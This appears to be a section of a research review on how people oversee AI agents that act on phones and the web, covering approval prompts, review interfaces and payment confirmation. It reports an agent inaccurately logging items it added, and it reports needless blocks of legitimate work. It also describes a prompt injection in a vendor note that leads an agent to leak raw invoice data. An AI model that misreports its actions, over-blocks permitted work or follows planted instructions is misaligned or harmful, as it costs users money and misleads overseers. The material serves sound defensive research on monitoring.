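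Participants usually chose "ask", so most of the rules did not settle anything in advance. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 that the tasks required. A "never" rule for spending would stop both the lounge pass and the airport ride. Private information was an easier case because no task required the assistant to read any, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". Yan suggests that a system could learn narrower rules from repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one person, and ask the user to confirm them.

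Outside an experiment, a system needs some way to assign actions to categories. Yan built a classifier that reads the name and description of each software tool an agent can call. Its label for the main type of action matched the human label for 90% of 100 tools it had not seen before. When Yan simulated a "never" rule, the classifier failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it should have allowed. A phone agent that taps through an app doesn't call a tool named "buy", so a model or a developer would also have to identify the tap that spends money for users' rules to work.

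### Missed steps and needless questions

Many systems give each action a score and stop those that score above a threshold. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this explicitly for phone agents. One model gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the action runs if its score is no higher than the threshold, τ. If the score is higher, a second model decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or abandon the action.

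A single threshold can't perfectly separate harmful actions from harmless ones because, in practice, their scores overlap. A "Continue" button that makes a payment might score lower than a "Delete" button that only removes a dish from the cart. A threshold low enough to catch the payment would also stop the deletion, and one high enough to avoid interrupting the user over the deletion would let the payment through.

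CORA sets its threshold from a collection of n example actions that people or software have labelled as harmful or harmless. The user chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of harmful actions that run automatically. CORA then takes the highest τ for which:

(number of harmful examples scoring τ or less + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, no more than nine harmful examples may score at or below the threshold. Choosing the highest threshold within the limit minimises interruptions. The guarantee holds on average, and only if new actions resemble the examples. Feng and colleagues give some examples more weight to allow for differences between apps, but apps unlike any of the examples remain a problem.

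The limit also applies to all the actions an agent proposes, most of which are harmless. Suppose 3% of dinner orders contain a mistake and each order takes 14 steps. In 100 orders, three of the 1,400 actions are wrong payments, or about 0.2%. An agent that never stopped for approval would still meet a 1% limit. The user would need a much lower limit, or a separate one that counts only payments.

A better recogniser can reduce both kinds of error. The MobileGrail tests show this, and also show one kind of error rising as the other falls:

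| Model | Unauthorised actions let through | Legitimate runs blocked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| MobileGrail, 2 billion parameters | 20.3% | 15.7% |
| The same small model before training | 34.1% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail, 1.6 billion, before its final training stage | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| MobileGrail, 1.6 billion, after it | 30.0% | 16.2% |

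Training greatly improved the two-billion-parameter model on both measures. The smaller version's final training stage mostly traded one error for the other, with fewer needless blocks but more misses. Sending the least confident cases from Yan's classifier to the user had the opposite effect, cutting misses from 14% to 11% but raising unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. Gemini and Kimi did better than the small models on both measures, but they run on remote servers, so every screen has to leave the phone.

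Needless stops are also more common in daily use than these percentages suggest, because most orders are correct. If an agent placed 1,000 dinner orders, 30 of them wrong, MobileGrail's two-billion-parameter version would stop about 24 wrong orders and 152 correct ones at the error rates in the table, and let six wrong orders through. Roughly six in seven stops would be needless. If the system stopped at every payment instead, the user would be asked 1,000 questions, including one about each wrong order, but might still approve some of the wrong orders.

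The price of a mistake can help decide between these policies. About 0.7% of the orders that MobileGrail allowed would still be wrong. If each order costs $60 and the user notices half the errors, asking about an allowed order would save 22 cents on average and take about ten cents' worth of the user's time. At Gemini's error rates, only about 0.1% of allowed orders would be wrong, and asking would save three cents. A very good recogniser could therefore justify skipping some questions, at least for people who do not insist on making the final decision. These figures are rough because the error rates come from planted attacks, not ordinary mistakes with dinner orders.

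Whether a question is needless also depends on what the system is meant to detect. The language model in Yan's experiment referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with three that the tasks required: two deletions and the $35 airport ride. The user had asked for the ride, so the question about it would be a false alarm in a system meant to detect conflicts. But the ride was also a payment, and many people want to see a payment before it happens even when they requested it.

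A system can combine a fixed rule with a model. The rule can stop the agent at every payment above an amount the user chooses, while the model checks the earlier steps for conflicts, such as the wrong contact for the landlord. The rule does not have to depend on recognising the right button, because the wallet or bank that processes the payment can ask for approval itself.

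## Whether people who review an agent's work catch its errors

A wallet or bank can make the agent stop before every payment, but stopping prevents a loss only if the user notices what is wrong. The rule for deciding whether a look is worthwhile used *d* for the share of errors that the user would notice. Several research teams have measured something close to *d*, mostly with people at desktop computers, and participants commonly missed about half of the errors.

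Users already rely on watching the agent themselves to prevent wrong purchases. For *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 people about agents that operate websites. They found that users often dealt with failures by supervising the agent and stepping in, which took considerable effort.

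### Wrong results that people accepted

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies, with 12 people each, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. It gives the user a live view, screenshots and a written list of its actions, and asks for approval before an irreversible step.

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once, as someone might after handing work to an agent. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

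| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong final results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The participant whose pizza order was wrong had also wanted garlic puffs and fries. They read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart. The cart held only two, so looking at it would have exposed the error. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between an agent's action list and its screenshots.

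The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

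These counts include errors that people noticed but could not fix or did not mind, so they do not measure *d* directly. For example, one participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough.

### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants found the written list of actions long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary was a short written account with links to screenshots. The specification was a checklist of requirements for the result, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that nobody wanted to bring a guest to the museum.

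Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these summaries to judge whether finished answers were correct. They could also consult the full record at any time.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Correct results judged correctly | Average time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

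The specification did best but took longest. However, each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed it as met, and reviewers could find the error only by checking more than the checklist.

Participants liked Magentic-UI's full record least, but those who ranked the designs for checking an answer put it first on average. They seem to have found the detail useful even though they did not enjoy reading it.

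### A faster review that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface based on the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshot, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four others with a copy of the original one. Half of the results in each set were wrong.

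The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of how much individual values typically vary:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the old one) / s

Here s is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups, and J is a correction, slightly below 1, for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

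When participants correctly identified a wrong result, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 seconds with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the standard deviation (s) of about 61.7 seconds gives −0.67. After the correction, this is −0.65, a medium-sized gain in speed.

Accuracy was only slightly higher with the new interface (77.1%) than with the old one (72.9%; g = 0.18). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The whole improvement came from two correct results that participants had rejected with the old interface.

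The new interface made participants more confident when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a wrong result rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.82 with the new one (g = 0.85). With the new interface, their confidence was higher when they missed an error than when they caught one, which averaged 4.23.

The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes no gain, and the interval for false confidence starts close to zero. A quicker check is still useful if it catches as many errors, but someone who feels sure after a quick check has little reason to look again before paying.

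### Why a reasonable process is convincing

Participants who accepted wrong results often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One of them, P4, wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

This is a natural way to judge work, since a sensible method usually makes a correct result more likely, but the result can still be wrong if the agent gets one detail wrong. A record of the dinner order might show that the agent opened the app, found the restaurant, added the curries and went to the checkout. Those steps look the same whether the food is going home or to the office. Shortening the record can make such mistakes harder to catch by keeping the steps and leaving out the details, which may be why people did worst with the flowchart.

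Seeing evidence also reassured people. One participant, P3, accepted a wrong answer because the interface showed support for every criterion they could think of. In the third study, participants often checked the parts easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Participants also used the process to find errors, so removing it altogether isn't a good solution. With the specification, some felt lost, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other summaries.

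Plans can be just as persuasive as finished work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people worked with a simulated assistant on six tasks. The assistant's initial plans were flawed for the three riskier tasks, which were exchanging currency, paying $12,000 towards a credit card debt and booking a television repair. Its plans for the three less risky tasks, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip, were correct.

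Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one, so their trust was almost no guide to whether a plan was right.

Even with a top-quality plan, 235 of 717 runs (33%) went wrong, and in almost half of those the agent had used a wrong value for some detail. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so current agents should fail less often.

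### Helping with the plan and approving each action

He and colleagues also tested whether people get better results by taking part. One group left everything to the assistant, one could edit its plan, one reviewed each action, and one did both. Those who reviewed actions saw the details of each one before it ran and could let it proceed, suggest a change or enter the action themselves.

| Task | No involvement | Reviewed actions | Edited plan | Did both |
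|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payment | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Two currency exchanges | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Weekday alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Each percentage is the share of participants whose task ended with the correct result. For the credit card payment, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so there is no evidence that reviewing the payment made it more likely to be correct.

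Users who approve actions one at a time can miss an action that the agent leaves out, as happened in the currency task. The user had asked to buy euros and then to sell dollars, but the plan combined the two transactions in one step, and the assistant carried out only one. Participants who reviewed its actions never saw a prompt for the missing transaction, because the assistant never proposed it. Similarly, a phone agent that forgets the second curry will not ask for approval to leave it out, so the user can notice the omission only by looking at the whole cart.

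Reviewing actions helped with the trip, where the assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, but more than three-quarters of the people who could correct it still ended up with a wrong result. With the alarm, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it made the result worse.

Taking part also required more mental effort and lowered people's confidence, without making their trust more accurate. In the Magentic-UI study, confidence rose while the number of errors caught stayed the same. A designer therefore can't tell from users' confidence whether a review screen helps them catch errors.

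### Checks that could not have found the error

People can check an agent's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The participants knew these tests covered only basic functions.

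They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). Yet in 65 cases they had done some checking beyond the required tests. The researchers traced where these checks fell short:

- In 40 cases, participants examined a risk connected with the task's requirements.
- In 35 of those, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they fixed the defect. They fixed two more by other means.

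In one task, the agent's code for a program that handled members' bills ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing cancelled charges might not. Similarly, a user who checks only that the total of a dinner order looks about right could miss a wrong address.

Participants usually did not realise that they had missed a defect. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent on a task was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they did not.

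Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Subject knowledge seems to help reviewers more than experience with agents does.

People may be more careful after an obvious failure, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code visibly failed, but only one of 11 when there was one correct result in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it is a particular problem with reliable agents, because almost every order they place follows a correct one.

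Feedback on missed defects may work better. After participants saw their results halfway through, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed in the second half, though no more frequent. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

Dissanayake and colleagues argue that a person who gives the final approval is meaningfully responsible only if they also understand enough of the work to judge it.

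### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Some pages are designed to make errors harder to catch. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang and colleagues compared supervising an agent with doing tasks unaided. The 22 participants watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator and also did half of the study's 16 tasks themselves. They could avoid a manipulative design by, for example, unticking a box that shared personal data.

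People supervising Operator did better than people working alone on ten designs, equally well on four and worse on two. When the site had preselected harmful settings, 80% of supervisors avoided them, compared with 33% of people working alone. With confusingly worded consent boxes, the figures were 82% and 45%. But only a third of supervisors avoided the design that disguised relevant information, and only a quarter avoided one that made an optional registration look compulsory.

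Much of this success was due to the agent rather than its supervisors. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are a better test of human judgement, and supervisors avoided them between 25% and 82% of the time. These percentages are rough because only about ten people supervised each design.

Supervisors often avoided a trick without recognising it because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This habit protects them when the page looks odd, but not when everything looks normal. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone.

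The screen layout added to the difficulty because Operator showed its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, such as whether it had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

### Software that points out what to check

If software could find the few choices that matter in an agent's run, users could check those instead of searching the whole run. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models can find these choices in software engineering.

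The benchmark has 300 examples in three equal groups. In one, the researchers removed requirements from a task's instructions, and the model has to find the choices the instructions no longer cover. In another, they changed what the code does without making its existing tests fail. The last group comes from real sessions in which a user later objected to a coding agent's decision. The model sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

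The researchers also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), a method for organising the record before the model reads it. For each session, EBG groups the user's request with the agent's actions and response, and links each item to its source.

On the real sessions, eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the decision from the plain record, and between 0.28 and 0.52 with EBG. The best models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions. EBG improved most scores, but even the best models were far from reliable.

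Sun and colleagues then measured false alarms, using 50 sessions that contained a decision worth showing the user and 50 that did not.

| Model | Decisions flagged, plain record | Decisions flagged, EBG | False alarms, plain record | False alarms, EBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly every session, so the user would still have almost as much to check. GLM-5.3 flagged far fewer but missed nearly half of the decisions that mattered.

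Whenever these three models failed on the real sessions with EBG, the material they had read included the relevant events, so finding the evidence was not the main obstacle. Some of the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues similarly produced evidence of a defect without realising what it meant.

A false alarm bothers the user less when it appears on a page they are already reading than when it interrupts them again. A missed error could be more dangerous, because a user who sees the restaurant's name highlighted may not look at the address. AgentMonBench does not test whether human reviewers catch more errors with this kind of help. The Magentic-UI study tested this with handmade links and highlights, and its participants caught no more errors.

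The case is stronger for software that makes an agent ask the user about a choice it would otherwise make on its own. Sun and colleagues added EBG to the coding agent Codex and compared its work on five research tasks with and without EBG. In one task, the plan did not specify which of two performance measures mattered more. Codex alone chose one and explained its assumption afterwards, but with EBG it asked the user first. A phone agent could similarly ask whether the user wants the cheapest restaurant or the nearest. These were single runs on tasks chosen to contain a known problem, so they illustrate the idea but don't measure how often it works.

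### From a desktop to a payment on a phone

None of these studies asked people to check a real payment on a phone. In some ways, a checkout should be easier to review. To judge the aquarium answer, a participant had to find out what the tickets cost, but someone who orders dinner already knows their own address and how many people are eating.

When one of the mock websites in the study by Tang and colleagues added an extra item to the cart, only 70% of the people shopping for themselves noticed and corrected it. This is probably the closest figure to a catch rate for purchases, though it comes from about ten people at desktop computers.

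People could catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use. Half of the results in the final Magentic-UI study were wrong, and the participants' only job was to judge them. A user whose last 30 dinner orders arrived correctly has less reason to check the next one closely. However, users might be more careful with their own money. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the $12,000 was imaginary, and participants earned a bonus of £0.05 for a correct result.

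Screen size could also matter. Magentic-UI placed the checklist, the record and the screenshots side by side. A phone has room for only one of these at a readable size, so a user who wants to compare the record with the cart has to switch between them and remember what each contained. But a single checkout page would avoid the divided attention that Operator's two panels caused.

Participants using the new Magentic-UI interface took an average of 221 seconds to review each result in full, which is worth about $2.77 at $45 an hour. Suppose 3% of $60 dinner orders contain an error that loses the full $60, and the user catches 13 in 24 of these errors, as those participants did. A full review would then save an average of $0.98, about a third of what it costs. At the same rates, it would be worthwhile only if an error would lose more than roughly $170. A brief look at the checkout that costs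 ten cents of the user's time is worthwhile for the same dinner if it catches more than about 6% of the errors.

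## What an approval screen should show

A brief check before payment helps only if the user can tell from the screen that something is wrong. Most approval prompts in current products show only one line with the raw command. ChatGPT Actions and, by default, the agent Manus ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, which leaves the user "essentially guessing", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

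Showing the exact command may not tell the user what it will do. Of the 290 user reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. On a phone, "Allow tap on Continue?" has the same problem because it doesn't tell the user what they would be buying.

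### An approved recipient and a forbidden file

Fully describing the next action may not be enough, because the evidence against it can come from several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. One vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

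Suppose an agent asks to send a file to an auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor, and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains data that the user said must not be sent out. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. In a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, the reviewer can see the problem in the request itself.

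The office address in the dinner order can cause the same problem without an attacker, because a later request to pay the restaurant doesn't show the address.

Hossain and colleagues' solution is the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitor records the agent's actual operations and ignores the agent's own account of them. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor attaches the history of everything that went into it. If the agent makes file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the rule is:

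L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L is a file's ancestry, and under the rule a new file inherits the ancestry of all its inputs. The raw rows therefore stay in the history of report.csv even if the agent copies or renames the file. A proper summary would also have those rows in its history, so the monitor must also check how the agent made the file. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restrictions and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown.

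### The experiment with four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested whether this helps reviewers by recruiting 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and giving each one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in total, about an agent working with email and calendars, cloud documents or purchases. Half of the requests broke a restriction.

The conventional prompt showed a short description of the action. The second screen added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's steps.

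The ledger contained the same facts as the third screen, but arranged them around the result of the action. In the auditor example, the text just above the buttons showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The text did not label this a violation, so participants still had to compare it with the instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
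|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Instructions and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points between the first screen and the last, and 22.5 of those points came before the ledger rearranged the information. After adjustment for differences such as task length, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the statistical model, runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Because this range includes zero, the rearrangement may not have prevented any mistakes.

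Participants seemed to work faster with the ledger than with the log, and they answered slightly more questions about the requests correctly (81.7%, against 76.7%). Their confidence also matched their accuracy a little better, whereas the faster review screen for Magentic-UI had made people more confident in their mistakes. But the ledger and the log both took about twice as long as the conventional prompt and were much more demanding.

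Participants did no better with the ledger than with the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. They approved seven of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, and that a small diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

A more informative screen can also make people refuse requests they should approve. If the rates in the table applied to 100 dinner orders, three of them wrong, the ledger would stop about one more wrong order than the conventional prompt, but also nearly six more correct ones. If each order is $60 and the user's time is worth $45 an hour, the ledger would prevent about 55 cents in losses per order and take 21 cents' worth of extra time. It would then be worthwhile only if each needless refusal cost the user less than about $6. A refusal costs far less than that if the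 user can open the checkout, see that all is well and continue, but it might not if the user has to start again.

These rates may not apply to dinner orders, because half the requests broke a restriction and the volunteers knew only what the screen showed.

### When the explanation itself could be wrong

The volunteers always saw correct statements, but a real monitor has to work out the consequences itself. In a separate test with 120 violations, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate requests.

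When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's own instructions, the monitor found only 30 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15. A general warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for checking the action against what the user asked.

The monitor can also block actions before they reach a person. With blocking on, one test agent carried out unauthorised actions in six of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Asking the user would then matter most when the monitor's verdict is "unknown".

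On a phone, the monitor could often return "unknown" because it needs a reliable record of every operation, and an agent that taps through a delivery app leaves mostly coordinates and screenshots. When Hossain and colleagues gave the monitor incomplete records and blocked every unknown case, the agent completed only 76.7% of the legitimate tasks. Instead of blocking these cases, it would be better to show the user which detail is missing, such as a delivery time that the system could not read.

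### The four principles at the pay button

The ledger follows four design principles: repeat the user's original request, show the exact action, state its combined consequence, and let the user check every claim. A pay screen for the dinner order could apply them like this:

| Principle | What the screen could show | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | "Two vegetable curries from the usual restaurant, delivered home at seven" | The order does not match the request |
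| Exact action | The restaurant and branch, the $60 total and the card | The wrong branch, or the employer's card |
| Combined consequence | "Paying now will send two curries to your office at 7:00 tonight. You cannot cancel once the kitchen starts cooking." | The food is going to the wrong place |
| Evidence | A link from each detail to the app page it came from, and a button that opens the checkout | A time that the agent never set |

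The approval screen has to show the request in the user's own words. For example, a user might ask for dinner for two at home at seven, and the agent might enter the office address. If the agent shortened the request to "dinner for two at seven", nothing on the screen would show that the address was wrong.

The screen should take the payee and amount from the checkout or payment system, not from the agent's description. The approval should apply only to the details the user saw. If a restaurant adds a fee after the user has seen them, the system has to ask again. Banking software developers call a similar rule "What You See Is What You Sign". OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a security guide for developers, requires that users can identify and acknowledge the significant details of a transaction.

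The screen's description of the consequence should include everything that would make the user refuse, including details the agent set much earlier. It could also show where those details came from. For a dinner order, it might say "office address, filled in by the app from your last order". This tells the user that nobody chose the address for this order, which gives them a reason to check it.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action. For a payment, that means showing the actual terms, such as "free cancellation until 6:15" or "no refund". A user might reasonably glance at an order with free cancellation but read a nonrefundable one carefully.

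All of this could fit on a generated card, one of the three kinds of view in AgentLens. The card would need the links, because it can repeat the agent's misreading of the app. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could encourage the overreliance it is meant to prevent. They have not yet tested whether people would notice such an error.

### Plain words before an irreversible payment

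Cryptocurrency wallets are a closer comparison to payments than the auditor's file. A wallet is software that holds the keys to a person's digital money, and the user approves a transaction by signing it. Nobody can reverse a signed transaction, yet the request often looks like computer code.

For *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When reviewing a request, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few looked at details like when a permission would expire. People who review a phone agent's dinner order the same way might miss a wrong time or delivery address.

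The researchers then compared an ordinary wallet screen with one that explained each request in plain language, for instance that a named service could spend up to 100 digital dollars on the user's behalf. The new screen also highlighted important details and labelled the risk as low, medium or high. Participants chose whether to sign each of six simulated requests.

| Request | Risk | Signed with ordinary screen | Signed with explanation |
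|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Exchange or move tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

The explanations made people more willing to sign harmless requests and less willing to sign dangerous ones. This is better than making people more cautious in general, which would have reduced approvals of both. The exception was the medium-risk exchange, which many more people refused.

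The risk labels may account for much of the improvement. Participants mentioned them more often than anything else, and one called them "the first thing I look at". Someone who refuses a request because its label is red may not understand the request, and would have little protection if the label were wrong. Another participant, P10, said of the explanations, "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation."

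The size of the effect is also less certain than it appears in the table. Qin and Duan report 128 participants, but the statistical test for the high-risk requests covers 103, and none of the participants had real money at stake.

### Account numbers that people fail to compare

Banks have long asked customers to check a payment before it goes through. One common method is to text the customer the amount, the recipient's account number and a code. The customer compares these details with the intended payment and types the code into the bank's website to approve it. If malware has changed the account number, the message will show the new number, so an attentive customer can stop the transfer.

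*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested this method on a simulated bank. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports the results: 21% of users failed to notice when half the digits in the account number had changed, and 61% of the altered transfers went through when only one digit in eight had changed.

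Kiljan (2017), in *Exploring, Expanding and Evaluating Usable Security in Online Banking*, repeated the one-digit test with ten students and longer, international account numbers. The instructions told them to compare the details carefully and refuse the transfer if anything differed. The students still approved 10 of 33 altered transfers (30%), and all 35 unaltered ones.

In two of those ten mistakes, the student spent 14 and 22 seconds on the approval and probably did not compare the numbers. In the other eight, the student spent at least 46 seconds and may well have looked but missed the change, so slowing people down would not necessarily have helped.

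Students who faced an altered transfer on their first attempt seemed to do better, though the group was too small to be sure. Three of these four students caught every alteration, compared with one of the other six.

People may also be better at catching a change made while they are typing. In the study for *IntegriScreen* (2020), a system that uses a phone app to check a computer for tampering, the test software changed three characters of an account number as participants typed it. They noticed and corrected 12 of the 15 changes. A phone agent fills in the details itself, so its user loses this chance to catch a mistake.

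Software can compare long numbers far more reliably than people. Alzomai and colleagues propose letting the customer photograph the payment page with a phone, which reads the numbers and compares them with the bank's message. Kiljan suggests that the customer enter the payee and amount on a separate, trusted device, which signs them so that nobody has to compare anything afterwards.

When a phone agent orders food, ordinary code could check whether the delivery address exactly matches a saved one, and the payment screen could then show that address's label, such as "Home" or "Office", in large type. The user would only have to decide whether the food should go there. The full address should still be one tap away in case the saved one is out of date.

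An approval screen should also explain the result of an automatic check. UK banks use a service called Confirmation of Payee to check whether the name the customer entered matches the name on the account. LBC's *Some people ‘ignoring crucial name-check warnings when making bank transfers’* reports that only 24% of more than 2,000 people surveyed for Lloyds Bank said they would recognise "no match" as a possible sign of a scam. A message such as "This account does not belong to the person you named" would be harder to misunderstand.

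Customers may not know what to check. A user study in Haupert's (2019) thesis on mobile banking in Germany, *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung*, found that people often did not know which steps were essential for security. Some checked the transaction details incorrectly and others skipped the check. Misleading information from the banks contributed to these problems.

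### When people stop reading

Even a clear screen may not keep people's attention. Hossain and colleagues trace the problem through three studies that predate AI agents. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog without weighing it if it looks like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. More encouragingly, Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

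According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People are evidently willing to object when an agent shows them something they can judge, although plans may also contain more to disagree with than routine commands do.

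Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous prompt. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being studied but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

Testers' attention seemed to decline with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of this decline may be because people who got through that many prompts were working faster from the start. The testers were also not protecting their own files. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

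For the $60 dinner order, a prompt would save about three times what it costs if users caught 17% of errors, but less than it costs if they caught only 5%.

Many people turn off prompts that keep appearing. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. On a payment screen, a "don't ask again" button would remove the last check before the payment goes through.

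If a phone agent stops only before payments and similar steps, people see fewer prompts and are less likely to become inattentive to them. A programmer can see 50 prompts in an afternoon, while someone who orders dinner once a week would take almost a year to see that many. But people see other dialogs in the meantime, and Böhme and Köpsell's result suggests that a pay screen should not resemble the notices they already dismiss. Changing the screen's appearance from time to time probably won't keep people attentive for long. In experiments with warnings, a new design made people more alert, but they became inattentive again when the old one returned.

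### Making it easy to refuse

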